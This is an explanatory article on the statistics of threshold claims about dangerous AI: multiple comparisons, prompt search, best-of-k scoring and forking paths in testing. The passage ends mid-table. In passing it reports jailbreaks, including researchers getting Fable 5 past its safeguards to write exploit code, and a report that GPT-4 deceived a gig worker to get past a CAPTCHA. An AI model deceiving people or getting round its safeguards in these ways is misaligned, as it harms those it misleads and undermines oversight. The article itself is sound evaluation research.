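# Multiple comparisons and prompt search in claims that an AI system crossed a threshold

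## What a threshold claim is and why the number of attempts matters

A threshold claim is a statement that an AI system has reached a level of dangerous ability or behaviour named in a rule or policy, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Testers support such claims by giving the system tasks and counting how often it succeeds. An AI system's responses vary with the wording of a prompt, and often between attempts with the same wording, so testers usually make many attempts before one produces the dangerous output. This exposes the claim to the multiple comparisons problem, which statisticians have studied since the 1950s. The more results a person looks through, the more likely it is that at least one will look striking by chance.

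### Who makes threshold claims and what follows from them

The companies that build the most capable models set most of the thresholds in use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual process in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. A developer writes down in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, tests new models for them, and uses the results to decide on safeguards and further development. The tests range from comparing a model's scores with those of earlier models to trials in which novices attempt part of a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without. Governments have started to rely on these frameworks. Developers promised to set thresholds in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, and the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 are part of a growing body of law that requires such frameworks, as Anterola,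 Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

Thresholds differ a good deal between companies. In the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. Companies also often rely on private internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify that a model has crossed a threshold.

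A developer may claim that its own model has crossed a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached "Critical", the level above High. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, made the firmer claim that Astra met the threshold, based on benchmarks and expert-led trials. By then OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it planned to restrict access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It released the model on 3 September with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), so crossing the threshold need not lead to a ban. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can either find and exploit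 unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal. The definition does not specify a success rate or a permitted number of attempts for either condition.

State evaluators make similar claims, sometimes about a rival country's technology. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July by the British and American government testing bodies, covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The model can therefore complete the attack, but not reliably. The political stakes of such reports are considerable. In an August commentary, the American security think tank CNAS (2026) cited five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025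 and urged the United States to act directly against China's AI developers.

In the most damaging recent case, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports the company's objection that a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) should not trigger the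 recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities.

The government had not published the threshold in this dispute. The legal outlet Just Security observed that it had released neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not compare the finding with a stated threshold. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's account describes what the researchers obtained from the model but not how many prompts they tried first.

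Testers have little official guidance on how to count the attempts in such a search. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes adversarial testing and the interpretation of results from its scope.

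### An invented dispute

Suppose a rule bars any AI system that an ordinary user could get to complete a forbidden task in more than 10% of attempts. To test one system, a team writes 200 prompts (the texts a user gives the system) and submits each one 20 times.

Each submission is a run, which is one attempt by the system at the task, from one prompt with one random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, so changing it can turn a refusal into a success even when the prompt stays the same. In every run, the model works inside a scaffold, which is software that provides tools, memory and repeated steps. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether the output counts as a success.

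About 200 of the 4,000 runs succeed, or about 5%. The best prompt succeeds in 5 of its 20 runs, or 25%. The testers announce that the system has crossed the threshold, because they found a prompt that succeeds far more often than one time in ten. They call their search elicitation, an effort to bring out the most a system can or will do. The developer answers that the system succeeds one time in twenty, half the permitted rate, and that the testers were fishing, meaning that they searched until something looked like a finding and then reported it as if they had not searched.

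Both percentages are correct counts, but neither depends only on the system. Kaur argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that an observed rate depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how the testers sampled. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

### The chance of at least one false positive

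Take the best prompt on its own first, as if the testers had written only that one. A statistician would start from a null hypothesis, the dull explanation that the data must overcome. Here it is that the prompt's true success rate, the rate over an unlimited number of runs, is no higher than one in ten. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For a prompt with a true rate of exactly 10%, the chance of 5 or more successes in 20 independent runs is about 0.043. (This is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, although people often read it that way.)

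By convention, researchers often reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value for the testers' best prompt is below this cutoff. But when the null hypothesis is true, a test at this level will still reject it up to 5% of the time, and each such rejection is a false positive. In the example, a false positive is a wrong conclusion about a prompt's success rate. All five successful runs may be real, and the prompt's true rate may still be 5%.

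Now let the testers run many tests. Write *a* for the chance of a false positive in one test and *m* for the number of tests, and suppose that the null hypothesis is true in every one. A single test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − *a*. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the others, the chance that all *m* avoid a false positive is (1 − *a*) multiplied by itself *m* times, or (1 − *a*)^*m*. The remaining probability is the chance of at least one false positive:

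1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*

With *a* = 0.05 it climbs quickly.

| Number of tests, *m* | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 200 | more than 99.99% | 10 |

The family-wise error rate is the chance of getting at least one false positive across a whole set of tests. A tester who tries 200 prompts and applies the 0.05 convention to each should expect some false positives even if there is no real effect. Formal corrections require stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

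The table shows the worst case for the testers, because it assumes that every prompt's true success rate is exactly at the permitted limit. The developer's explanation is less extreme and puts the true rate at 5% for all 200 prompts. One such prompt has only about a 0.0026 probability of at least 5 successes in 20 runs. Substituting 0.0026 for *a* and 200 for *m* gives about a 40% chance that the best of 200 equally weak prompts would do at least as well as the one the testers reported.

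That probability is too high for the testers' result to be convincing by itself, but too low for the developer to dismiss it. If instead one prompt truly works 25% of the time and the other 199 work about 4.9% of the time, the overall rate is still 5%, but the chance that some prompt reaches 5 successes is about 74%. The observed result is more likely in this second case, but by a factor of less than two, and the 4,000 runs would look much the same in both cases.

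The formula's result can be too high or too low for a real search. Prompts that reword one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, which usually makes the chance of at least one false positive lower than the formula gives for the same number of tests. But the actual number of tests may be higher than 200, because the testers may also have tried several scaffolds or judges and chosen a combination after seeing results (statisticians call such choices forking paths).

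### Mistakes in both directions

A false accusation can take a product away from its users for weeks, as the Fable 5 order did, or support a case for sanctions. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real crossing because it took effort to find. A tester who stops after one refused prompt learns very little, even if nobody can accuse them of fishing. Trying many prompts is ordinary good practice, and the Frontier Model Forum lists repeated runs with varied prompts among the ways to check that a result is consistent.

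The running example can produce this second error too. A prompt with a true success rate of 15%, clearly above the threshold, would have at least 5 successes in 20 runs only about 17% of the time, so a tester who required that many would usually miss it. Finding no harmful output across a large set of prompts can also be weak evidence when the harm is rare. Kaur considered how far a test of 520 prompts with no harmful output should shift belief between a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000. That result multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence.

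The harm at stake determines whether a false alarm or a missed threshold crossing is the worse error. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring how much AI adds to a person's ability to do harm, argues that safety studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a model that pushes a malicious actor past a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm. The paper recommends studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. In the example above, 20 runs per prompt falls far short of that standard. The paper also recommends correcting leniently for the number of tests, since strict corrections can hide real risks, and publishing p-values both with and without the correction. The argument is persuasive for a first screening, where a false alarm leads to a few more tests,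 but weaker when the next step is a recall.

The effort behind a finding also affects how dangerous it is. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A technique scores low for "ease of weaponization" if it needs skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works on the first or second try. That criterion supports the developer in the invented dispute, since the testers needed 4,000 runs. But much of that effort went into finding the prompt, and a user who copies it from a website does not have to repeat the search. The proposed scale accounts for this with a separate score for discoverability, which is high when a technique is already widely known and available online.

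## Stating what is claimed and how repeated attempts are scored

The testers and the developer in the invented dispute agree on the counts but disagree about whether the counts show that the system crossed the threshold. Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "the system can do it", which has at least four meanings. A long search for a working prompt is good evidence for the claim under some of these meanings and no evidence under others.

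### Four kinds of claim

The weakest claim is an existence claim, that the system can produce the dangerous output at all. One verified success proves it, however many failures came before, so testers may search for as long as they like. Failures cannot disprove it and can only show that success is rare with the prompts and scaffolds the testers tried. For a language model, the claim is also close to trivial, because the model picks each word partly at random and so has a tiny chance of producing almost any text. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, counts a problem as within a model's ability only if the chance of solving it exceeds a fixed minimum, set to separate stable ability from "lucky guesses".

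A best-prompt claim holds that at least one prompt available to the user makes the system's true success rate higher than a stated rate. It is hard to show that such a prompt exists without searching for one, but the runs that led the testers to pick a prompt tend to overstate its true rate. New runs can refute the claim for that prompt. To refute it for the whole system, the developer would need a capable search that found no prompt above the stated rate. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets a demanding standard for such a search, requiring evaluators to be better than potential attackers at finding ways to misuse the system.

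A typical-use claim is that the system succeeds above a stated rate across a stated range of use, such as the questions that chemistry students ask it. Testers have to describe the range and then draw prompts from it without regard to how well they work, because searching for strong prompts would bias the sample. A low success rate in a representative sample refutes the claim, even if one unusual prompt works every time. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability in roughly this way, as average performance that exceeds a baseline across a whole distribution of queries and prompts and holds up under small changes of wording.

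In *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, Kikkert draws a similar distinction for people, between control, which makes success in given circumstances more than luck, and the availability of an act across many circumstances. A system that succeeds reliably with one prompt but fails when someone rewords it has something like control without the wider availability. It could satisfy a best-prompt claim but not a typical-use claim.

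Finally, a propensity claim holds that the system tends to act in the dangerous way unprompted. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. If a prompt requests the harmful act or blocks every other way to reach a goal, the system's response is poor evidence of how often it would choose that act in ordinary work. Searching through thousands of such prompts does not improve the evidence. Testers need to use ordinary situations, and the claim fails if the behaviour disappears when they remove the instructions or pressure that invited it.

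Propensities may also need their own mathematics, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues. In the usual model of capability, the chance of success rises with ability, so more ability never hurts. In the paper's model of propensities, each task has a lower and an upper limit, and a system can fail by falling outside either one (by being too cautious or too rash, for example). The paper tested the model on risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these traits led to predictable differences in performance. Barnett and Thiergart had written in 2024 that evaluators lacked even theoretical approaches to measuring propensities. The newer work begins to fill that gap, although a trait such as color preference is very different from a tendency to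 deceive or sabotage.

### The claim in the invented dispute

The rule in the dispute concerns what an ordinary user could get the system to do, so the testers are making a best-prompt claim. They claim that at least one prompt within an ordinary user's reach makes this system, in this scaffold, complete the task in more than 10% of single runs.

The developer's figure of 5% does not refute that, because it is an average over the 200 prompts the testers happened to write, and the average can be low even if one prompt is very effective. The figure is also not good evidence about typical use unless users write prompts much like the testers'.

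So the testers were entitled to search, but they cannot give 25% as the success rate of the prompt they found. Suppose again that all 200 prompts have a true rate of 5%. There is still about a 96% chance that at least one of them will succeed in 4 or more of its 20 runs, an observed rate of at least 20%. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores selects partly for luck. The testers need to correct for this, or run the prompt again, before they compare its rate with the 10% limit.

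### What one success proves

Barnett and Thiergart argue that when a system completes a task, the success sets a lower bound on its capabilities. Later work with better prompts or scaffolds may reveal more, but cannot undo the demonstration. They cite a benchmark of software flaws on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts, so the original 5% was a correct lower bound but no guide to the most the model could do.

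The argument assumes that the success came from ability and not from luck. The encyclopedia entry *Abilities* (2010) gives the philosopher Anthony Kenny's counterexample of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and cannot do it again. The entry also distinguishes a simple sense of "able", in which anyone who rolls a six was able to roll one, from a sense that requires some control over the result. The distinction between ability and luck matters more for AI when luck could easily produce the output. A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses, but luck could not plausibly get it through every step of the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 once completed.

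One genuine success also gives little information about a prompt's success rate. A prompt with a true rate of 0.26% would succeed at least once in 20 runs about 5% of the time. One success therefore supports an existence claim far better than a best-prompt claim with a 10% limit. It is also unclear how far a success in one setting carries over to another. Real tasks may be harder than test tasks, or, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, they may allow approaches that the testers never tried.

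Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, sorts experiments by purpose and applies a different standard of evidence to each kind. He was replying to critics of research on scheming, in which a system strategically pursues goals that conflict with what its developers want. The critics complained that much of this research relies on anecdotes and lacks control conditions, meaning comparison runs without the factor under study. One of their examples was a well-known report that GPT-4 had tried to hire and deceive a gig worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out software. A researcher had suggested the hiring site and done the web browsing for the model.

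Hubinger agrees that controls are critical in studies of propensity, because a tester can get a model to show almost any propensity by instructing it to. He considers them important but not always necessary in studies of capability, because a simple demonstration may be enough if only a capable system could have produced the behaviour. He warns, though, that testers can easily overrate how sophisticated a behaviour is. He thinks controls matter least in red-teaming, where one team looks for failures in another team's safety work. One counterexample is enough to disprove a universal claim such as "the model always acts in line with its specification", whatever a control run would have shown.

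That reasoning holds for universal statements, but many threshold rules are not universal. The rule in the invented dispute permits success in up to 10% of attempts, so a single counterexample does not break it. Comparisons can also matter after a red team has shown that safeguards can fail. Amazon's researchers needed no control to show that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's later tests of weaker models addressed the separate question of whether the failure gave attackers anything new.

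### One-shot and best-of-k rates

Once a claim includes a rate, somebody has to decide what counts as a try. The one-shot rate is the share of single runs that succeed. The best-of-k rate, which programmers call pass@k, is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Write *p* for the chance that a single run of a given prompt succeeds. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs has the same form as the chance of at least one false positive:

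1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For three one-shot rates, the formula gives these results.

| One-shot rate | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 98% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | more than 99.99% |
| 25% | 76% | 99.7% | more than 99.99% |

The choice of *k* can decide whether a system has crossed a threshold. A prompt that works 5% of the time is well under the 10% limit if an "attempt" means one run. If an attempt means a session in which the user may try three times, the same prompt succeeds in 14% of attempts and is over the limit. The rule should define an attempt, and the sensible definition depends largely on the consequences of failure. Best-of-*k* scoring suits a user who can retry in private without consequences, while a user whose first failure alerts the defenders is closer to the one-shot case. There is also a limit to how large *k* can fairly be. *Transformation-Augmented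 GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 because more tries give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck.

Achieving the best-of-k rate in practice also requires someone to recognise the successful run. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one run per problem, and 70.2% when one success in 100 runs was enough and automatic tests picked out a correct program. A version with extra training solved 37.7% with one run and 77.5% when the tests could choose among 100, but only 44.5% when the researchers instead submitted the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability.

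Dangerous tasks also differ in how easily a person can tell which attempt worked. A person attacking a computer can often see whether the attack has worked. A novice with 100 different laboratory protocols may have no safe way to find the correct one, so the one-shot rate is a better guide to the danger in that case.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets the gap between the two rates as a sign of solutions that a system can produce but does not produce consistently. More training may make those solutions more common, but the paper cautions that a best-of-k rate neither predicts nor limits how well the system will perform after training.

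### Different quantities with the same name

Research on jailbreaks shows how badly comparisons can go wrong when people don't state the scoring rule. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined "attack success rates", the usual measure of how often a technique gets past a model's safeguards. They object to comparing rates that estimate different things, but not to red-teaming that only aims to find examples of bad behaviour, which they describe as a kind of existence proof.

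One published study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival on the same model. Its own method generated 392 outputs per harmful request (8 runs in each of 49 set-ups). A scoring model chose the most promising output, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted it. The rival method got one output per request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using a scoring model to choose the output made only a modest difference, so the 0.89 is close to the rate at which at least one of 392 outputs succeeds, while the 0.31 is the rate for a single output. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. As the table above shows, a 1% success rate on a single try becomes 98% over 392 tries. The rival method might still be worse, but comparing these two rates doesn't show that.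 A fairer test would have given it 392 tries as well.

Their second case is a study that gave its baseline fewer tries than the methods it tested. The study tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models and counted a request as a success if at least one of about 50 tries worked. As a baseline, it submitted each request unchanged, but only once. Chouldechova and colleagues ran each of the study's 160 published requests, unchanged, 50 times on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study. At least one run succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best method had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The 83% and 88% are not directly comparable because the two teams used different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most outputs. Much of the elaborate methods' apparent strength may have come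 from trying 50 times.

Scores with the same label can be defined differently. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of tasks on which at least one of several prompts works, while others use it for the success rate of the single prompt that works on the most tasks. If one prompt works on four tasks out of ten and another works on four different ones, the first definition gives 80% and the second gives 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues also separate scores on the tasks that researchers used to tune their prompts from scores on new tasks. Most of these scores tend to rise with the number of prompts or set-ups in the pool, so readers cannot interpret them without knowing that number.

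### Why equal averages can give different best-of-k rates

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* works with a prompt set's average one-shot rate as *p* only if every prompt in the set has the same rate. In each of the three sets below, every prompt poses a different task and the average one-shot rate is 5%.

| True one-shot rates in the set | Average one-shot rate | Best-of-20 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 64% |
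| Half succeed 10% of the time, half never | 5% | 44% |
| One in twenty always succeeds, the rest never | 5% | 5% |

A best-of-k rate counts each task as a success at most once, however many of its k tries succeed. In the last set, every prompt either always works or never works, so 20 tries give the same rate as one. In the first set, each extra try raises every prompt's chance of succeeding at least once.

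Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They collected 49 outputs per request in each of 49 set-ups, using 100 harmful requests and two Llama 2 models. The average one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 in all but the most extreme set-ups, while the best-of-49 rate rose considerably across the range. In the set-ups with high best-of-49 rates, many requests succeeded less often than in other set-ups, but more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries. The original study had concluded that some set-ups made the models more vulnerable. The reanalysis suggests that the average vulnerability to a single try hardly changed, and that the best-of-49 rate rose because successes were spread over more requests.

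The distribution of one-shot success rates also determines how quickly further tries raise the overall success rate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. For any one problem, the chance that every try has failed shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over the whole set, it usually shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of *k*, because a few problems with extremely low one-shot rates remain unsolved after many tries. For example, if one-shot rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing every time would be 1/(*k* + 1), which is 10% after nine tries, compared with 0.2% for a single problem with a one-shot rate of 50%.

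This makes it risky to predict the result of many tries from a few. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a test cannot resolve one-shot rates below one divided by the number of runs. In the invented dispute, a prompt with a true rate of 1% would show no successes in 20 runs about 82% of the time, although a user who tried it 392 times would almost certainly succeed. They propose fitting a curve to the distribution of one-shot rates, treating the rates for problems with no successes as somewhere near zero, and calculating best-of-k rates from the curve. On simulated data, this predicted the speed of improvement with about a tenth of the error of the standard method. The calculation still depends on an assumption about the prompts that have not yet succeeded.

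### Estimating a best-of-k rate from stored runs

If testers have kept the result of every run, they can estimate a best-of-*k* rate without making new batches of *k*. For example, if they ran a prompt four times and only the first run succeeded, three of the six possible pairs of runs include the success, so the estimated best-of-2 rate is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the formula instead gives 1 − 0.75², or 44%. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased. Its estimates are too low on average, because an observed rate that is too low by chance lowers the estimate more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it.

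Their unbiased estimate does the pair-counting for any numbers. With *n* stored runs, of which *c* succeeded, it is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs that all failed. If fewer than *k* runs failed, the second number is zero and the estimate is 100%. The estimate is right on average because any *k* stored runs, chosen without looking at their results, are *k* independent tries.

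For the best prompt in the invented dispute, *n* is 20 and *c* is 5. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of its runs, and 3,003 of those choices contain only failures, so the estimated best-of-5 rate is 81%. The shortcut gives 76%. Neither figure accounts for the testers having chosen this prompt because it had done well. If its true one-shot rate is 5%, its true best-of-5 rate is 23%, and the "unbiased" estimate of 81% is far too high. That estimate is unbiased only if the testers picked the prompt without looking at the runs used to calculate it.

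*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives two further conditions for using the formula: the runs must be independent draws from the same prompt, and *n* should be reasonably large compared with *k*. With 20 runs and *k* = 20, the estimate is 100% if any run succeeded and 0% otherwise. Chen and colleagues used 200 runs per problem for values of *k* up to 100. The testers also should not pool all 4,000 runs as if they came from one prompt, because the formula would then estimate roughly the chance that a user succeeds at least once in *k* tries when picking a prompt at random from the testers' list for each try.

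These calculations require the result of each run and the prompt that produced it, which a published percentage does not provide. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the logs from earlier work lacked the detail needed to recalculate the rates.

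## Recording every choice the testers made

A log of every run is enough to recalculate a best-of-*k* rate, but it doesn't include the testers' reasons for choosing their scaffold and judge or for stopping when they did. If earlier results influenced those choices, a p-value can be misleading even when the testers calculated only one.

### How a single analysis can carry many comparisons

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain how this happens to honest researchers. Some researchers fix every detail before they see any data, including which cases to exclude and which groups to compare, and then run that one test. Others run many tests and report the best result. Gelman and Loken think a good deal of research falls between these extremes. A researcher looks at the data and runs only the analysis that seems most sensible. With different data, the researcher would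 have found another analysis just as sensible and run that instead.

When critics raise the multiple comparisons problem, such researchers reply truthfully that they ran one test. Their p-value can still be too low, because it depends on what they would have done with each data set that could have turned up if the null hypothesis were true. If some of those data sets would have led to a different test, and that test could also have come out significant, the real chance of a false positive is higher than the reported one. Gelman and Loken admit that it can seem unfair to criticise people for tests they never ran, but they answer that anyone who relies on a p-value has already accepted reasoning about data that never occurred.

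One of their examples is a 2013 study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink than women at other points in their cycle. The data came from 100 volunteers on the internet and 24 students. Beall and Tracy answered their critics by saying that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, drawn from earlier work. Gelman and Loken believed them, but found that the hypothesis left a lot open:

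- **Colour.** The study combined red and pink. A pattern in only one of them would also have fitted the theory.
- **Days.** The study compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and dropped the rest. If many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have dropped those days too, and honestly called it standard practice.
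- **Sample.** The pattern appeared in both groups. Had it appeared in only one, the difference in age could have explained why.

Three options for colour, two for the days and three for the sample give 18 possible analyses, and a significant result in any of them would have supported the same theory. In a later blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman (2018) calls this "multiple potential testing" and says that choices made while preparing the data matter as much as choices made while analysing them.

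The same thing can happen in the invented dispute. Suppose the developer is right that every prompt has a true success rate of 5%, so the best of 200 prompts has about a 40% chance of reaching 5 successes in 20 runs. Suppose also that the testers would have moved to a second scaffold if no prompt had reached 5, and that results in the two scaffolds are independent. Their chance of finding a prompt to report is then 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If the first scaffold produces one, they never build the second and can truthfully say that they used only one scaffold, but their procedure still raises a false alarm 64% of the time.

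### The forks in an AI test

Testers of AI systems can adjust far more choices than Beall and Tracy could. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about 30 that a researcher can change after seeing results. Ten of these matter most for a claim that a system crossed a threshold.

| Choice | How an early result can influence it |
|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Testers rephrase after a refusal and stop rephrasing after a success |
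| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) | They add a role or goal that makes the act more likely |
| Temperature (a setting for how random the output is) | They raise it when every output looks the same |
| Seeds | They try new seeds after a near miss |
| Scaffold version | They upgrade after poor results and drop the earlier runs |
| Tools | They add a tool when the system gets stuck |
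| Model version | They report the version that gave the clearer result |
| Judge and its cut-off | They accept partial successes once they see how few are complete |
| Excluded runs | They put failures down to technical faults but keep successes from the same set-up |
| Moment of stopping | They stop when a prompt passes and carry on when it falls just short (stopping early can be valid if they fix a suitable rule beforehand) |

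With two options for each of the ten choices, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths through the test. With three options, there are 59,049. The testers in the dispute wrote 200 prompts, so two options for each of the other nine choices would give 102,400 paths.

These paths are not independent tests, so putting 1,024 into the formula for the chance of at least one false positive would greatly overstate that chance. Many paths reuse the same runs. If the testers make the judge stricter, they re-score the same 4,000 outputs, and every output that failed before still fails. If they exclude a dozen runs, the other 3,988 stay as they were. A new scaffold or model version needs new runs, but a prompt that works in one version will often work in the next. The number of paths measures how much freedom the testers had, but the equivalent number of independent tests is smaller, and nobody can calculate it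 without knowing how closely the results agree.

### How far these choices move results

Vaccaro measured the effect of such choices on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers to make 2,430 versions of one experiment. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ran from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked versions that showed human-like anchoring in three families of models and presented them as a robustness check. Some of the spread reflects real differences between models, so the range overstates the effect of arbitrary choices alone.

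Changing the judge makes a cleaner comparison because the outputs stay fixed. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judging model with 12 differently worded sets of instructions. The share of responses it judged harmful varied by up to 24.2 percentage points. A shift half that size could decide whether a model crosses a 10% limit. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that an earlier judge flagged about twice as many cases of murder as it should have in a test of misaligned behaviour, and that the size of the error varied between the models being compared. A gap between two models also fell from 0.083 to 0.002 when the researchers measured both in the same session.

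*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examined how the choice of model and prompt affects statistical tests run on a model's judgments. The researchers had 18 models label texts such as tweets and party manifestos, using five to seven prompts for each of 37 tasks. They then used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. Where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. Where human labels did show a difference, at least one combination failed to show it in 98.1% of cases. With only the seven best models, both figures were still close to 70%.

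Those odds apply to someone who searches for a wrong answer. A researcher who picked a reasonable combination without searching reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. The human labels are an imperfect reference, since a non-significant difference may still be real, and newer models may do better. But errors were most common when the p-value was close to 0.05, as it is for the best prompt in the invented dispute (0.043).

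In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered a plan before collecting data, then tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one point. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, but its effect varied by model. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. A tester therefore can't assume that a scaffold with little effect on average has little effect on a particular result. Switching between multiple-choice and open answers, which were scored differently, changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. Replacing the judge with a simple keyword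 rule would have changed four of five exploratory findings.

Comparisons between systems may hold up better than absolute scores. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, changing the system prompt shifted the scores but preserved the gap between the leading models and the rest. Threshold claims depend on absolute scores, so this result does little to support them.

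### Choices that make an ability disappear

A developer who hopes to find nothing has the same ten choices. They can test without tools, use one plain prompt and a strict judge, and stop after the first clean batch. Each decision may look reasonable by itself. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that when a claim about a model leaves out the elicitation, it is really a claim about "a testing configuration". It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which better elicitation made a much bigger difference on some tasks than using a newer version of the model.

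Luck can also help a developer. Suppose the true success rate is 15%, above the limit, in each of five equally good set-ups. The developer makes 20 runs in each and reports only the lowest rate. The chance that at least one set-up produces no more than one success is about 62%, and the developer could then report a rate of 5% or less. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a related practice, in which some companies report results only for a model with its safeguards switched on. This can make the model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak.

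### The record to keep and publish

A usable record covers the search as well as the result.

| Entry | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
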